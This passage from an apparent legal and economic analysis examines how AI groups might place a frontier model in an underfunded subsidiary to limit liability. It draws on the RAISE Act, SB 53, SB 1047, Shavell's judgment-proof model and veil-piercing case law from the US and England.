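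The RAISE Act covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* contrasts this limit with SB 53. Because the test applies to the model, a group that kept selling the model in New York would not escape the law by moving the company that trained it to another state.

The RAISE Act also defines "person", which SB 53 does not, and includes any "group of persons acting in concert". Two affiliates that share a training run on their parent's instructions fit that description well. New York's Attorney General could treat them as one person and add their computing together, which would avoid the gap in California's law. The same argument could make the parent and the model company a single frontier developer, and both would then bear the duties. A court might hesitate to go that far, because the phrase comes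 at the end of a long, conventional list of business forms and the legislature gave no sign that it meant to merge corporate groups.

Large frontier developers must also file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement lists everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the past five years. If the parent is a listed company, the statement lists only owners of at least 50 percent. A model company that had taken on the training role would therefore have to name its parent, so the office would not have to work out the ownership structure itself.

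The developer must renew the statement every two years, after any material change, and whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred, even to an affiliate. The statement must cover the developer and its owners but not the model's buyer, although the office can ask for more information. Only large developers have to file, so a training subsidiary sold to a buyer with little revenue might have to disclose the sale and then stop filing once its former parent's revenue no longer counted.

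The state learns from the disclosure who owns a company, but the disclosure does not make the owner responsible. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A separate clause preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company may be responsible for the harm.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the terms of an earlier agreement between the governor and legislators. Under those terms, a developer reporting an incident could describe the limits of its knowledge if an "unaffiliated third party" had modified the model. This provision would not have covered changes made by the developer's own affiliate. The amended act omits this provision.

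### The clause on corporate formalities in SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a stronger provision in 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the bill, contains a clause directing courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies. Each company would have owed the full amount, so the state could have collected all of it from the richest. The clause applied to lawsuits by the Attorney General, who would have had to prove two things.

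One condition was that the companies, in developing their corporate structure, "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability". Purpose is hard to prove when the same structure also saves tax or attracts investors, and the most revealing documents may be confidential legal advice. The steps also had to be unreasonable, but company law exists partly to let owners limit their liability, and the bill did not specify how much was too much. The condition could also have been hard to apply to a group that set up a well-funded subsidiary for good reasons and only later drained it of money, because it covered steps taken in developing the structure.

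The Attorney General also had to show that, as a result of those steps, the structure "would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages, or injunctive relief". This is easier to prove, since a court can compare the model company's €50 million with the sum at stake. Including injunctive relief (court orders to do or stop doing something) would have helped the Attorney General where a subsidiary had enough money but only its parent could change the model or shut it down.

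In the running example, the recovery condition would probably have been met after a large accident, so the case would have depended on the purpose of the corporate structure. A memo recommending the model company as a way to keep claims away from the parent would have been strong evidence. Without such a memo, the Attorney General could have pointed to how little money the company had compared with the harm its model could cause, and to the lack of any business that required a separate company. Acheson, Chou and Epstein wrote in *California Passes Leading AI Safety Bill, Awaits Governor Approval* that courts "may" disregard corporate formalities under the bill, but the text used "shall", so a court that found both conditions satisfied would have had to disregard them, within the limits of other law.

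SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) report that he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered, which gives no reason to think he objected to its clause on company groups. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act revived that clause. Both laws leave existing remedies in place, so a state can still ask a court to pierce the corporate veil under general company law, but the court would not have the instruction SB 1047 would have given.

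California did pass a law in 2025 against a different way of shifting blame. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A parent company can still argue that its subsidiary was responsible. Louisiana moved in the opposite direction from SB 1047 in its general law on company groups. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024) narrowed the grounds on which courts may disregard the separation between affiliated companies.

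### Small fines and the value of the duty

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million each | $3 million each |
| Affiliates' revenue counts towards size | No revenue test | Yes | Yes |
| "Person" includes a group acting in concert | Yes | Not defined | Yes |
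| Express clause making affiliates pay | Yes, on two conditions | No | No |

SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum fine would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The model company could not have paid either fine, so the group would have had a strong financial reason to make that company the developer.

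Under SB 53, a group would save little in fines by using an empty subsidiary, even if a long series of violations added up to more. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is roughly thirteen minutes of the parent's turnover, if a euro is worth about a dollar, and the model company could pay about fifty such fines from its own assets. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

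A group that shifted the role would mainly avoid the work and publicity of writing a framework that the state can enforce against it, publishing risk assessments and reporting serious incidents. The fines apply only to large developers, so a company that fell below the revenue threshold would escape both the heavier duties and any fine for neglecting the lighter ones. SB 53 also gives the Attorney General no express power to take a model off the market. Such a power would have put pressure on the parent whoever held the role.

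SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm that others cause with their models, as Latham & Watkins points out, and the RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue for violations. But victims can still seek compensation under ordinary law, and a single accident could produce claims far above $1 million. A subsidiary with few assets could still save its parent a great deal of money on such claims.

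### Federal law and the White House Accord

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules. Wiley Rein's lawyers see tension between New York's law and the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state laws with a single federal one. If a federal law replaced them, its definition of the regulated developer would determine whether moving training to a subsidiary also moved the duties.

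The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September 2026, relies instead on promises from particular companies. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page document calls for the companies to have four layers of checks, including evaluations by outsiders and independent supervision at board level. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

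These reports name the signatories by their familiar business names, so it is unclear which legal entity in each group made the promise. "Google" could mean the operating company or its parent, Alphabet. Basu lists Elon Musk's company as xAI, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) identifies Musk with SpaceX. In a contract, that difference could decide who has to pay. It matters less for a voluntary promise, because a chief executive who signed at the White House would be embarrassed to explain that a subsidiary now owned the model and had promised nothing. An unrelated company that bought the model would not have that problem, because it never signed.

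## Economic theory: why a company that cannot pay takes less care

Putting a subsidiary without assets in the provider role shifts the cost of a serious accident to the victims and may also make such an accident more likely. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how a company's assets affect the care it takes.

### Shavell's model

In the model, a company that may cause an accident chooses how much care to take. Care costs x, and an accident causing a loss of L happens with probability p(x). Each extra euro of care lowers this probability, but by less than the one before. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)L, is as small as possible. At that point, one more euro of care prevents one euro of expected harm, so −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is the change in probability per extra euro of care.

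Suppose the company is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If its assets y are smaller than the harm L, it can lose at most y. A company that cares only about its average result will then choose the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)y, and it stops adding care when −p′(x)y = 1. Because y is smaller than L, the company stops too soon. A poorer company stops even sooner, and one with very few assets takes no care at all.

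An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A model has a 1 percent chance of causing €1 billion in harm, and €3 million of testing would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. Testing is worthwhile for society because it lowers the expected harm from €10 million to €2 million, a saving of €8 million. But the model company in the running example has only €50 million to lose, so testing lowers its own expected loss from €0.5 million to €0.1 million. The company skips the tests because they would cost it €3 million and save it only €0.4 million.

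The tests reduce the company's chance of losing everything by 0.8 percentage points. They pay for themselves only if the company has at least €375 million in assets, because 0.8 percent of that is the €3 million they cost. This threshold does not depend on the size of the harm, as long as the harm exceeds the company's assets. If the accident would cost €20 billion, testing would save society €160 million in expected losses but would still save the model company only €0.4 million.

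The threshold is lower under the negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than it should have. If courts regard the tests as proper care, a company that runs them owes nothing even after an accident. Testing then removes the whole 1 percent risk of having to pay, so the threshold at which it becomes worthwhile is €300 million.

| Company's assets | Saving from €3 million of tests, strict liability | Saving from €3 million of tests, negligence |
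|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €0.4 million | €0.5 million |
| €300 million | €2.4 million | €3 million |
| €375 million | €3 million | €3.75 million |
| €1 billion | €8 million | €10 million |

Negligence does not always have this advantage. Shavell treats care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. In the example above, negligence keeps the advantage even if the company pays for the tests in cash. Che and Spier (2008), reviewing earlier research in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, point out that victims cannot claim money a company has already spent on safety. Victims therefore in effect bear part of the cost, and some companies may take too much care. In the example, this lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, to about €374 million, and the model company is far below the threshold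 under either rule.

A company with few assets also takes on too many risky projects. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the AI example, testing a model and the harm expected after testing together cost society €5 million, so releasing it is worthwhile only if the benefits exceed that. The model company skips the tests and expects to lose only €0.5 million, so it gains from any release that earns more than that. It would sell a model worth €1 million despite €10 million in expected harm.

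The company would not buy insurance voluntarily either. At a fair price, €1 billion of cover for the untested model costs €10 million, of which €9.5 million would pay for harm that the company could not pay for without insurance. Shavell shows that a company which cares only about its average result will buy no cover here. Legislators can instead require insurance or minimum assets, and Shavell (2005) analyses both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

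In the running example, though, the parent's managers decide whether to run the tests, and the parent is rich. In the model, the choice depends on how much the decision-maker can lose. If limited liability holds, the parent can lose only its shares in the model company, worth about €50 million, so a group with €40 billion in turnover would skip the tests for the same reason as a small independent firm. It would run them if an accident also cost it at least €325 million elsewhere, for example in lost customers, because its total stake would then reach €375 million. A parent may well have that much to lose if it has a famous brand or expects a court to hold it liable for its own carelessness.

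### Making a company poor on purpose

Shavell takes a company's assets as given, but a corporate group can choose how much each of its companies holds. If the parent kept the provider role and had to compensate victims in full, it would run the tests, at an expected cost of €5 million including damages. If it instead moves the role to the model company and skips the tests, its expected cost falls to €0.5 million, which saves it €4.5 million. Victims, who would otherwise have received full compensation, now expect to lose €9.5 million. Their loss exceeds the parent's saving by €5 million, and this is a net loss to society because the skipped tests would have prevented more harm than they cost.

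In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki predicted that American businesses would shield their assets so widely that court judgments for money would lose their force. He compared the legal system to a poker game in which players who put no chips in the pot can still win. He argued that companies had left their assets exposed mainly because shielding them took too much paperwork, and that computers had made the paperwork cheap. He expected competition to push reputable companies into copying the first ones to try it.

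In one of the methods he describes, an operating company sells goods on credit and transfers its customers' debts to a finance subsidiary, which buys them with money borrowed from a bank. The operating company then pays most of this money to its shareholders. If its products injure someone, the victim can seize the company's shares in the subsidiary, but the bank has first claim on the subsidiary's assets. The company most likely to injure people therefore has little of value, although the business as a whole is as rich as before.

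LoPucki points out that a group can isolate its assets as well as its risks. An AI group could keep the weights, the computers and the brand in the parent and charge the model company for their use. If the model company took in €20 million a year and paid €19 million of it in licence fees, it would build up little for victims to claim. The fees would also look like ordinary business expenses.

James White replied in *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998) that this wasn't happening. White considered mass accidents caused by large businesses the important cases, since ordinary claims are too small to justify the trouble and are usually covered by insurance. He used Compustat, a database of the accounts of almost all American listed companies. According to Schwarcz's summary of the results in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, the share of company assets pledged to lenders had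 not risen. The typical company held about $1.75 in assets for every dollar it owed, and this ratio showed no long-term trend. Companies also carried about as much liability insurance in 1995 as in 1981. White took the insurance as evidence against LoPucki, because a company that could escape its debts would be wasting money on premiums.

These figures are good evidence against a general collapse of liability among listed companies. They are much weaker evidence about subsidiaries, because Compustat combines the accounts of a parent and its subsidiaries. The parent and the model company in the running example would appear as a single rich business. White also examined 22 randomly chosen companies in risky lines of work and found no significant trend towards more subsidiaries. But a group needs only one poor subsidiary in the right role, and a count of subsidiaries doesn't show how much money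 each holds.

White mentions prominent companies that paid their subsidiaries' liabilities after disasters. A group may pay to protect its reputation or end a lawsuit, and victims then receive money that a strict reading of company law would have denied them. A group is least likely to pay when the damages exceed what its reputation is worth to it.

Schwarcz agrees with White that judgment-proofing is unlikely to spread, but for a different reason. When unrelated companies trade, each wants fair value for what it gives up. A company that sells its factory receives cash, which its victims can claim just as they could have claimed the factory. They lose out only if the company then pays the cash to its shareholders. The sale also has costs, including tax on any gain, which in 1999 could take 35 percent. Related companies don't have to bargain for fair value, because the arrangement only has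 to benefit the company that controls them both. Schwarcz therefore thinks judgment-proofing is more likely within a group, though he believes existing law imposes costs that outweigh the gains.

Selling the model to a financially weak buyer could be almost as tempting as naming a subsidiary as provider. Schwarcz's distinction suggests that the subsidiary is more tempting, since a buyer would want payment for taking on the risk. But a buyer with €5 million in assets and a 1 percent chance of losing them has an expected loss of only €50,000, so it could accept a modest fee and leave the seller nearly all of the gain. LoPucki, in later work that Schwarcz discusses, describes this kind of bargain, in which one company takes the risks, another owns the assets, and a contract divides what they save at the victims' expense.

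The €4.5 million gain in the example would hardly cover the legal fees, tax and disruption of reorganising a group with €40 billion in turnover, which also helps to explain why large companies seldom try judgment-proofing. If the possible harm were €20 billion, and the parent could pay it, the gain would be €42.5 million. A group that had never found judgment-proofing worthwhile for factory accidents or delivery vans could therefore find it worthwhile for a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

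### Emptying a company by borrowing

Che and Spier show how a company can become judgment-proof through its choice of loans. Their first example is New York's taxis in the 1990s. A taxi permit, called a medallion, was worth about $275,000, but owners often borrowed so heavily against it that accident victims could collect little. Some owners also divided large fleets into companies that held two or three medallions each.

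In their simplified example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value and brings in $200 in cash. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that causes $1,000 in harm. If the loan is secured on the medallion, the lender is sure of repayment and so charges no interest. After an accident, the lender takes the medallion and the victims get the $200. If there is no accident, the owner keeps the $200, so the owner's average gain is $180.

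If the victims were paid before the lender, the lender would lose everything after an accident and would demand about $333 in repayment to cover that risk. The owner would then keep only $167 after a safe year, or $150 on average once accidents are included. Secured borrowing is therefore worth $30 to the owner, all of it taken from the victims, whose expected compensation falls from $50 to $20.

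For a fixed amount of borrowing, the secured loan leaves victims with less money, but it can also make accidents rarer. Suppose the chance of an accident is 20 percent, and the owner can lower it to 10 percent through effort that costs $18 and saves society $100 on average. With the secured loan, an accident costs the owner $200, so the effort saves the owner $20 on average and the owner makes it. If victims are paid first, the owner has only $167 to lose, so the effort saves $16.70 on average and the owner doesn't make it.

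But the owner can also choose how much to borrow. An owner who also borrows against the $200 of cash income and spends the money at once has nothing left to lose, and so takes no care. Che and Spier would therefore let lenders be paid before victims only up to a limit, which in the example is the $300 needed to buy the medallion. The owner would then gain nothing by borrowing more, and would take care.

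In a corporate group, the lender can be the parent. Suppose the parent in the running example had put €40 million into the model company as a secured loan and only €10 million as shares. The company would still hold €50 million, but after an accident the parent would take back its €40 million first, unless a court ranked the loan behind the victims' claims. The parent would then stand to lose only €10 million, and the tests would save it just €80,000. Unlike the taxi owner, the parent does not benefit from cheaper outside credit, so Che and Spier's argument for secured loans gives little support to this one.

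### Whether owners should pay

The most direct remedy would be to make shareholders pay what their company cannot. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed this in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) for torts, which are wrongs, such as careless injury, that do not depend on a contract. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their ownership. If the model company caused €1 billion in harm and could pay only €50 million, the parent, which owns all of it, would owe the remaining €950 million. The parent would then weigh the €3 million cost of the tests against the whole harm, and would run them.

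Hansmann and Kraakman accept that some small companies could not survive under this rule. But they argue that if a company is profitable only because it doesn't pay for its accidents, its victims are subsidizing it, and it may not deserve to exist. Shareholders would still have limited liability for debts to banks and other lenders that can negotiate their own protection.

The best-known economic defence of limited liability is by Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, who give six reasons for it:

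- Investors spend less on watching the company's managers.
- They need not watch each other's wealth, which would matter if a rich shareholder might have to pay for a poor one.
- Shares change hands easily, so a better-run company can buy a badly run one.
- Every share of the same kind has one price, which reflects what the market knows about the company.
- Investors can safely spread their money over many companies.
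- Managers can take on risky but worthwhile projects without exposing investors to ruin.

These arguments strongly support protecting people who own a few shares in a large listed company, but they apply much less well to a wholly owned subsidiary. The parent already runs the subsidiary, there are no other shareholders to watch, and the subsidiary's shares do not trade. The parent's own shareholders would keep their protection even if the parent had to pay the subsidiary's debts. Only the argument about risky projects still has much force, because a parent facing unlimited claims might abandon a valuable model that it would otherwise have released. But the parent faces the same exposure when it releases a model itself. Hansmann and Kraakman cite scholars, including Phillip Blumberg, who would end limited liability within corporate groups and keep it for ordinary investors.

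Easterbrook and Fischel concede that accident victims bear an uncompensated risk, but argue that it is small because companies have their own reasons to buy insurance. Shavell's result casts doubt on this when the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets, and so does evidence that Hansmann and Kraakman obtained from the insurer Aetna in 1990. Aetna had about 350,000 policies with American businesses outside the 500 largest. Basic cover was about $300,000, $500,000 or $1 million per accident, and only about 2.5 percent of the companies had additional cover of $5 million or more. These amounts may be enough for an accident involving a delivery van, but they are far below the $1 billion in property damage that California treats as catastrophic.

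Hansmann and Kraakman recognise that a rich parent might respond to unlimited shareholder liability by selling its subsidiary to an owner with few other assets. This weakness is particularly relevant to AI groups. If the parent in the running example sold the model company but kept control of the model by contract, it would no longer be a shareholder and would owe nothing under their rule, although a rule that applied to the party in control would still cover it.

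### Duties enforced before any harm

A safety duty can work even on a poor company if the company must comply before it may begin the regulated activity. Shavell discusses direct safety regulation of this kind as a remedy for the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a regulator refuses to let the model company release its model without the €3 million tests, and the release would earn €10 million. The company will run the tests whether it has €50 million or €5 million, because it cannot release the model without them. It needs enough money to pay for the tests, but it does not need the €375 million it would take for the threat of damages to make it run them.

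The AI Act takes roughly this approach by requiring a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold. California's SB 53 relies on fines instead.

Duties backed by fines fall in between. A regulator can discover missing tests before any accident, so a company is more likely to be caught than to cause a catastrophe, and a fairly small fine can be enough. If the regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering the skipped €3 million tests, a fine of €30 million makes testing the cheaper choice, and the model company could pay it. At a 2 percent chance, the fine would have to be €150 million, three times what the company has. Even a rich company may ignore a duty if the fine is too low. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not by itself make a company spend €3 million on tests, even if the state were certain to find out.

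Regulation also has limits unrelated to the company's assets. Shavell points out that it works only as well as the rules the regulator can devise. The engineers who develop a new AI model may know about dangers that no rule mentions. The threat of damages would give a company with enough assets a reason to act on that knowledge, but the model company has too little to lose. Regulation also does not make a company pay for the harm that remains after it complies, so it may still release models that cause more harm than they are worth.

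Performing the duty itself also takes money, because a provider has to pay people who can test a model, investigate incidents and write reports that a regulator can rely on. The model company could hire the parent's engineers, but they would take instructions from the parent, and the arrangement would last only as long as the parent wanted. A regulator might find the paperwork in order at release but have no assurance that anyone would be available to do this work a year later.

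The model company needs money most when something goes wrong. It couldn't pay €100 million to retrain the model if that were the only way to fix a dangerous fault. Withdrawing the model may cost less, but only the company that runs the servers can switch it off, and in the running example that is the parent. If the developer has published the weights, copies will remain in use even after it stops distributing them. A serious accident would also bring claims larger than the model company's assets. The company would then have nothing more to lose, and its creditors would want any money it might spend on repairs.

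Criminal penalties do not depend on a company's wealth in the same way, because a manager can go to prison even if the company has no assets. Shavell includes them among the possible remedies but notes that they are costly for society to impose. Another is to extend liability to a related party, which reduces risk if that party has its own assets at stake and can control what the company does. The parent in the running example meets both conditions.

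### Rich groups and poor providers

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether the leading AI companies will be judgment-proof, one of several things that could weaken their reasons to take care. In his introduction, he highlights the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the high initial cost of safety research, much of whose benefit goes to competitors. He also highlights the damage that one company's accident could do to the whole industry's reputation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and sees a case for compulsory insurance against catastrophic AI risks. He states that the company did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported.

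Whether an AI company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident and on the company's finances at the time, which can change quickly. A developer with high turnover may still be unable to pay if it spends nearly all its income on computers and owes large sums to lenders. In Shavell's model, a group whose assets exceed the possible harm has the full incentive to take care.

But a group's wealth helps victims only if they can collect from it. The parent in the running example might survive a €20 billion claim, equal to half its annual turnover. The model company's €50 million would cover only 0.25% of that claim. If the model company is the provider and limited liability protects the parent, victims face a judgment-proof defendant even though it belongs to one of the richest groups in the industry.

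## Court decisions: when a parent answers for its subsidiary

Victims who cannot collect enough from the model company can seek money from its parent in two ways. They can ask a court to pierce the veil, which means making the parent pay the model company's debt. Or they can sue the parent for its own carelessness in running or supervising the work (direct parent liability). Scholars have counted how often American courts pierce the veil. Direct liability depends more on what the parent did, and the leading judgments are the best guide to it.

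### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, analysed 1,583 American decisions reported up to 1985. Courts pierced the veil in 40 percent of them, always in companies with few shareholders or in corporate groups. In all nine decisions about publicly traded companies, the shareholders kept their protection. People who own shares in a listed AI developer are therefore unlikely to be held liable through veil piercing, but the developer itself can be held liable for a subsidiary it owns.

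| Decisions in Thompson's count | Number | Share pierced |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,583 | 40% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 42% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 31% |
| Claims against a parent company | 386 | 37% |
| Claims brought by a government | 218 | 58% |

The low figure for torts surprised lawyers. Most commentators had expected courts to be more generous to accident victims because, unlike banks, they cannot protect themselves in advance. Thompson's explanation is that judges presume the company is separate from its owner and look for misconduct that would justify ignoring the separation. The most common misconduct is misleading the other side about who will pay or how much money the company has, and courts pierced the corporate veil in 94 percent of the decisions that mentioned it. Tort victims can rarely show this, because someone such as a pedestrian hit by a company's van has usually been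 told nothing about the company. Excluding the decisions about misrepresentation, courts still pierced more often for contracts (34 percent) than for torts (27 percent). When tort victims tried to reach a parent through its subsidiary, courts agreed in less than a quarter of the decisions.

Later counts give different results for torts. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) describes a study of decisions from 1986 to 1995 in which tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims. It also describes Peter Oh's much larger study of cases from 1658 to 2006, which counted fraud claims separately because fraud can be treated as either a tort or a breach of contract. Courts pierced in almost half of Oh's 2,908 cases, and slightly more often for torts than for contracts. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen combined their own sample of 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 with earlier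 samples and found no significant downward trend in piercing. Together, the counts show at best a small advantage for accident victims over lenders.

The rate also falls when the sample contains only parents and subsidiaries. In *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups*, Matheson (2009) examined 360 such decisions from 1990 to early 2008 and found that courts had pierced the corporate veil in about a fifth of them. This sample is the closest match to the running example, although most of the subsidiaries were in ordinary lines of business.

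Thin capitalisation, which American judgments call undercapitalisation, seems the natural argument against the model company. In Thompson's count, courts pierced in 73 percent of the decisions that mentioned its presence. Those were only 120 of the 1,583 decisions. Among the 226 tort decisions, 12 mentioned it, and courts pierced in nine of those 12. Courts thus took the argument seriously when they accepted the facts behind it, but twelve tort decisions are too few to predict much. Judges would also have to decide how much money is enough for the particular business, since the model company's €50 million would be ample for a restaurant chain but far too little for a model that could cause €1 billion in harm.

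Taking money out of a company may matter more than starting it with too little. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, reviewed more than 300 decisions from almost four years, all of which upheld piercing claims. In about three-quarters of them, the judge could rationally have found either that the owners deceived creditors or that they improperly removed the company's assets, which Gevurtz calls siphoning. Because the sample includes only successful claims, it does not show how often siphoning leads to piercing, but it suggests that a victim's lawyer should look for siphoning. If the model company pays €19 million of its €20 million income to the parent in licence fees, the lawyer will ask whether an unrelated company would have agreed to that price.

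The law also differs from state to state. A 1989 Texas statute allows piercing for contract debts only if the owner used the company to commit actual fraud, mainly for the owner's direct personal benefit. It did not deal with claims by strangers injured in an accident. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes how a judge applied the Texas standard strictly in a dispute over a $29 million investment that never arrived. The judge dismissed the piercing claim but let a separate fraud claim continue. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, Thompson found only eleven decisions, none of which pierced the veil. A group can choose where to incorporate its model company, though courts elsewhere do not always apply that state's law to victims' claims.

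### Why the counts do not give the odds

These percentages cover only disputes that reached a published decision. About two-thirds of federal cases with a piercing claim settle, and many other claims never reach a court. Thompson warns that litigants who understand the law will settle or abandon the clearest cases. For instance, a parent that expects to lose because its subsidiary had almost no money has good reason to settle before trial.

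Suppose, for example, that 1,000 victims have claims that a subsidiary cannot pay. The law clearly favours the parent in 600 cases, so those victims give up. It clearly favours the victims in another 200, so the parent settles. Courts decide the remaining 200 and pierce the veil in 40 percent of them. The parent therefore pays 280 of the 1,000 victims. If instead 200 cases were hopeless and 600 were strong, the parent would pay 680 victims, but the published piercing rate would still be 40 percent.

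The AI group also differs from the usual defendant. Many of the companies in these counts belonged to one person or a family who kept poor records and mixed business money with their own. A parent with €40 billion in turnover will have separate accounts, signed minutes and lawyers who know the case law, which makes piercing harder. But one accident involving a powerful model could injure thousands of people who had no dealings with the group, and a judge might be reluctant to leave them without compensation. No count contains enough similar cases to show which factor would matter more to a court.

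### Taxis, a swimming pool and a failed bank

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court considered a taxi fleet like those in Che and Spier's later economic model. William Carlton owned shares in ten companies, each with two taxis and the legal minimum of $10,000 in accident insurance. One of the taxis ran over John Walkovszky, who argued that the ten companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs, staff and garages, and that Carlton had divided the fleet to cheat people like him.

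The court held that these facts were not enough to make Carlton pay personally. If the ten companies were actually one business, Walkovszky might collect from the other nine. To collect from Carlton, he had to show that Carlton was running the business as his own, for example by moving personal money in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Buying only the minimum insurance was lawful, and the majority thought the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented because, in his view, Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of money and drained their income. Walkovszky later rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton ran the taxis as his personal business, and the courts let the case go ahead.

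The distinction between the business and its owner could help victims of an AI accident. Carlton was an individual shareholder, whereas the parent in the running example is a company that trains the model and runs the servers. A New York court could therefore treat the model company as a fragment of a business that the parent itself conducts. Carlton could also point out that he had bought the insurance the legislature required. An AI group could not make that argument under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53, because neither sets a minimum level of insurance.

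California's Supreme Court was less tolerant of a company without capital in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961). A girl had drowned in a public swimming pool rented and run by a company that never had substantial assets. The court held that people who take an active part in running a company may have to pay its debts if they gave it no real capital, or a trifling amount compared with the business and its risks. It sent the case back because the dead owner's estate had not yet had a chance to contest the claim about the accident. Since many leading AI developers are based in California, this is probably the most useful American precedent for arguing that €50 million is too little. The parent would reply that €50 million is not trifling, and that nobody could have known in advance how large an accident to plan for.

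Governments succeed more often than private claimants, and Thompson attributes much of their success to the purposes of the statutes they enforce. The clearest example is *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944). Federal law then required the shareholders of a failed national bank to contribute extra money, up to the face value of their shares, to help pay its depositors. Investors had exchanged their bank shares for shares in a holding company, which became the bank's shareholder and could not pay the contribution. The US Supreme Court made the holding company's own shareholders pay, although the trial court had found that they set up the company in good faith. It reasoned that investors must not be able to defeat a policy Congress had enacted by adding a company.

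An AI regulator could make the same argument about a model company placed between the parent and the provider's duties. But Thompson regards the precedent as a special case, because the banking statute had expressly removed shareholders' limited liability and Congress later repealed that rule. No AI statute makes shareholders pay, so the regulator would have to persuade a court that the AI law's policy is to bind the party in control, even though the law names only the provider or the company that trained the model.

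### The narrow English rule

English courts are stricter about when a parent answers for its subsidiary. *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), a Court of Appeal case, concerned an English company that mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States through an American subsidiary. Workers at a Texas factory fell ill. After the first lawsuits, Cape closed the subsidiary and arranged for new companies to handle the sales. A Texas court awarded more than 200 claimants about $15 million in a case Cape did not defend. Cape kept its assets in England, so the claimants asked the English courts to enforce the award, which required them to show that Cape itself had been present in the United States.

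The Court of Appeal refused to treat the group as a single business merely because the companies worked closely together, or to treat the American companies as Cape's agents, because they ran businesses of their own. It accepted that Cape had chosen its structure partly so that future claims would fall on another company in the group, but said the right to do this was "inherent in our corporate law". On that reasoning, a parent that sets up a separate company for its AI model before any accident has done nothing wrong, even if it admits that it did so to avoid future claims.

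The UK Supreme Court restated the rule in *Prest v Petrodel Resources* (2013), a divorce case. Michael Prest controlled companies that owned several houses, which his former wife wanted transferred to her. Lord Sumption held that a court may pierce the veil only when someone already has a legal obligation and deliberately uses a company under their control to evade it or frustrate its enforcement. Prest had not done this, since the companies acquired the houses long before the marriage broke down. His former wife still won, because the court inferred that the companies held seven properties on trust for him. Some of the other judges doubted that one principle could cover every case, but no English court has since made veil piercing easy.

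The word "already" matters most for an AI group. A parent that names the model company as provider before release has no existing liability to evade. If it moves its assets after an accident, or after a regulator has ordered it to fix a model, it is much closer to falling under Lord Sumption's rule.

An English tax case shows how a court can treat the party in control as liable without piercing the corporate veil. English law charges a property tax on the "owner" of an empty building, defined as the person entitled to possession. To avoid the tax, landlords granted leases to shell companies with no assets or business, then let those companies be dissolved or liquidated. In *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale Borough Council* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the argument for veil piercing, because the tax builds up day by day and the landlords were not evading a debt they already owed. But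 it allowed the local councils' claims to proceed on a different ground. The tax was meant to encourage owners to bring empty buildings back into use, which only someone with real control of the building could do. On the facts alleged, the landlords therefore remained the owners despite the leases.

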